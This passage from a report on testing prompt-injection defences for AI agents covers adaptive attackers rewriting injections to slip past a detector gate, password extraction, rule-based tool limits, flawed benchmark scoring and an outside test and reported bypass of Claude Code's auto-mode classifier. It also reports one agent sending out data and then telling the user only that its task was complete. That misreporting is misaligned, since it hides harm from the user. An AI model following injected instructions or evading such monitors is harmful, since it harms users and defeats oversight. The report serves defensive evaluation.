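Old attacks are also a poor substitute for an attacker who adapts. Jain and colleagues saved the texts from 62 contests that the attacker won and replayed each series three times against each defender. The texts worked in 67.2% of trials against the model the attacker had originally faced, but in 11.8% of trials against the other two models. A team that borrows attacks from another system's test may greatly overestimate how safe its own system is.

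Defenders can also learn. When the defending model kept its record of earlier attempts, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% across three scenarios, with 54 contests in each condition. A result screen could similarly keep a history for each source and, for example, check an email more strictly if the sender's last five messages raised alarms. Such a history helps only if the attacker practises on the live system rather than a private copy.

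Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses, which the average obscured. In follow-up tests with 60 contests per defender, attackers got a protected password out of Opus 30 times and out of Gemini 3 times. With the forged reviewer score, they succeeded against Gemini 26 times and never against Opus. Adding a paragraph that told the models to trust the original task over later additions cut successes with the forged score from 13 of 45 to none, across all three defenders. In the password scenario, the count stayed at 18 of 45. An operator who changes the agent's model should therefore repeat the test for each kind of harm.

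Jain and colleagues tested models without tools or a result screen, and most of their scenarios had only five contests per pair of models. The exact rates will therefore not apply to a deployed agent, but the rise from almost zero is too large for small samples to explain.

### When evading the check weakens the attack

An injection has to get past the detector and make the agent obey. Changes that help with one can hurt the other, and attackers had this problem in two small tests.

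Ghadamyari and Habibi tested Kev, the small gate in their web-page experiment, against an attacker that could see its scores. The attacker, Llama-3.3-70B, rewrote the planted instruction on each of 200 pages up to eight times, and received Kev's score and the answering model's reply after every attempt. All 200 pages ended up scoring below 0.35, under the gate's threshold of 0.5.

| Instructions | Success with the mitigations alone | Success with the mitigations and the gate |
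|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| Rewritten to lower the score | 6.5% | 3.5% |

Kev failed completely as a detector on the rewritten pages. But fewer of the attacks worked than before, because the answering model was also less likely to follow instructions that no longer addressed an AI. Someone who looked only at Kev's verdicts would have concluded that the attacker had succeeded, so the first run in the test plan checks whether the rewritten text still works as an attack.

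The gate probably accounts for little of the difference between 6.5% and 3.5%. It let all the rewritten pages through, so the difference must come from chance or from other passages that it dropped. With 200 pages, 3.5% is seven successes, and the true rate could be from about 2% to 7%.

The attacker was also fairly weak. It had eight attempts and no access to the gate's weights, and it used an open model for rewriting. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers scores, but with far more computing, and found texts that passed the detector and still worked against the agent. Ghadamyari and Habibi propose testing stronger attackers next.

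The other test was of Progent, which uses rules written by a language model to limit an agent's tools and their arguments. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* tested it on three AgentDojo suites, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule writer. The researchers wrote one adaptive attack by hand to try to make the rule writer grant a permission the attacker needed.

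| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack did worse than the ordinary one, which suggests it was a weak test. The researchers think the wording meant to make the attack look safe to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow its instructions.

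The agent ignored the injections in the workspace suite even without a defence, so only the other two suites, with eight user tasks each, are useful for the comparison. Three runs gave nearly the same results, but they used the same tasks and settings, so they don't show how Progent would do on other tasks. Progent's developers had earlier reported success rates of 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks, using GPT-4o.

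Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The drop in completed tasks might be smaller with a stronger model.

Fixed limits are plausibly harder to beat than detectors, because an attacker who persuades the model still can't make it complete a call the rules forbid. One hand-made attack on one small model can't establish this. The researchers acknowledge that, and they single out attacks that use only permitted actions for future testing. The refund cases in the section on limits suggest that such attacks may be Progent's real weakness.

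### Counting successes correctly

Scoring errors can change a test's results more than the choice of defence does. Shaw (2026) audited an injection benchmark in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* and found several errors that produced believable but wrong numbers.

The benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether some suppliers are in a database, and an injection tells it to look up the suppliers' bank details and mail them to a stranger. Both requests involve a database query, so an agent that ignores the injection and does only the user's task would still count as compromised.

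Shaw scored the same 258 attack runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when scored by tool name, but only 1.2% when scored by the arguments of the call, such as the address the mail went to. In 53 of the 56 apparent successes, the agent did nothing the attacker wanted.

The benchmark also failed to deliver most of its attacks. It inserted the attack text only if a description of the data source exactly matched one of four phrases, and otherwise left it out without warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 attack texts never entered the test environment, though the benchmark counted all 43 scenarios as attacks. After Shaw corrected the delivery and the scoring, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from a reported 62.8% to zero.

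An attack success rate of zero also needs checking, since an agent that never opens the planted file can't be attacked through it. Llama reached the planted text in 41 of 43 scenarios, so it had the opportunity to obey. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could not make valid tool calls, so Shaw calls its security unmeasurable rather than good. Llama's result still doesn't prove that it is safe, because the attacks were fixed and rather subtle.

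Shaw's replacement software rejects a test before it runs if the planted text has no valid location, if the user's task would never lead the agent to it, or if the attacker's goal is impossible in that environment. After the run, the operator can sort each attempt by how far it got:

| How far the attempt got | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| The agent never requested the planted content | Nothing, so report it separately |
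| The screen withheld the content | The detector worked |
| The agent read the content but proposed no harmful call | The agent's model resisted |
| The agent proposed a harmful call and the gate blocked it | The gate worked |
| The harmful call ran with the attacker's arguments | The attack succeeded |

Suppose the agent requests the planted content in 40 of 100 attempts and the attack succeeds in 4. The success rate is 4% of all attempts but 10% of those in which the agent requested the content, and a report should give both. The last two rows also give the gate's miss rate on attacks that got past the detector and the model.

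Sorting attempts this way requires a record of every tool call, with its arguments and result, because the agent's final reply can leave out what it did. In the one successful attack on GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the study, the agent sent out the data and then told the user only that the original task was complete.

Automatic checks make other mistakes. Jain and colleagues warn that theirs can miss a leak when the model repeats the protected value while refusing. Ghadamyari and Habibi used a language model to review the successes in their main results, and it classified about 95% of them as genuine. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, which is practical when there are few to check.

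Small tests cannot rank good defences. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting a drop in the attack success rate from 60% to 35% takes 62 attacks per defence. Only 1 of 43 attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Terra without any defence, so a defence could prevent at most one successful attack. None of the differences between the defences on that model was statistically significant.

### What zero successes can show

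In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of an outside test of auto mode, in which a classifier checks Claude Code's proposed actions. Anthropic had commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and had no access to the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

How much this shows depends on what counts as an independent trial. By the calculation in the previous section, no successes in N independent trials rules out a rate above about 3/N with 95% confidence:

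- If all 720 runs are independent, the limit is 3/720, or about 0.4%.
- If the ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, there are only 72 independent trials, and the limit is 3/72, or about 4%.

The true figure is probably between the two. Opus 4.5's results over repeated attempts suggest that runs of one scenario tend to end alike, so 4% is the safer figure.

Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, which their developers had optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than the models tested. In Jain and colleagues' replay experiment, attack texts worked far less often against a new target than against the original one. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 with auto mode on might do better, but this test doesn't measure how much better.

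It also shows very little about auto mode, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it, leaving the classifier almost nothing to catch. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

The same test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and no review, and 5.83% of the time with automatic review of its actions, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI had released a newer version of the review by the time Anthropic published these figures. The test used a browser connection from Trajectory Labs, so it left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions.

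A two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is better evidence about the classifier. Apollo inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions, so the test didn't depend on whether a model would fall for an injection. Anthropic then used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

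The unseen attacks make it unlikely that Anthropic had only patched the examples it received. But the published account does not describe Apollo designing new attacks against the strengthened version, which would be the next round of an adaptive test. Those attacks could raise the 7% again.

Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that, later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a way past auto mode. It worked in most of a small number of runs and did not rely on the model following planted instructions. This does not contradict the zero result, because the 72 scenarios contained nothing like it. According to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that the classifier is a best-effort convenience and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with control of outbound traffic.
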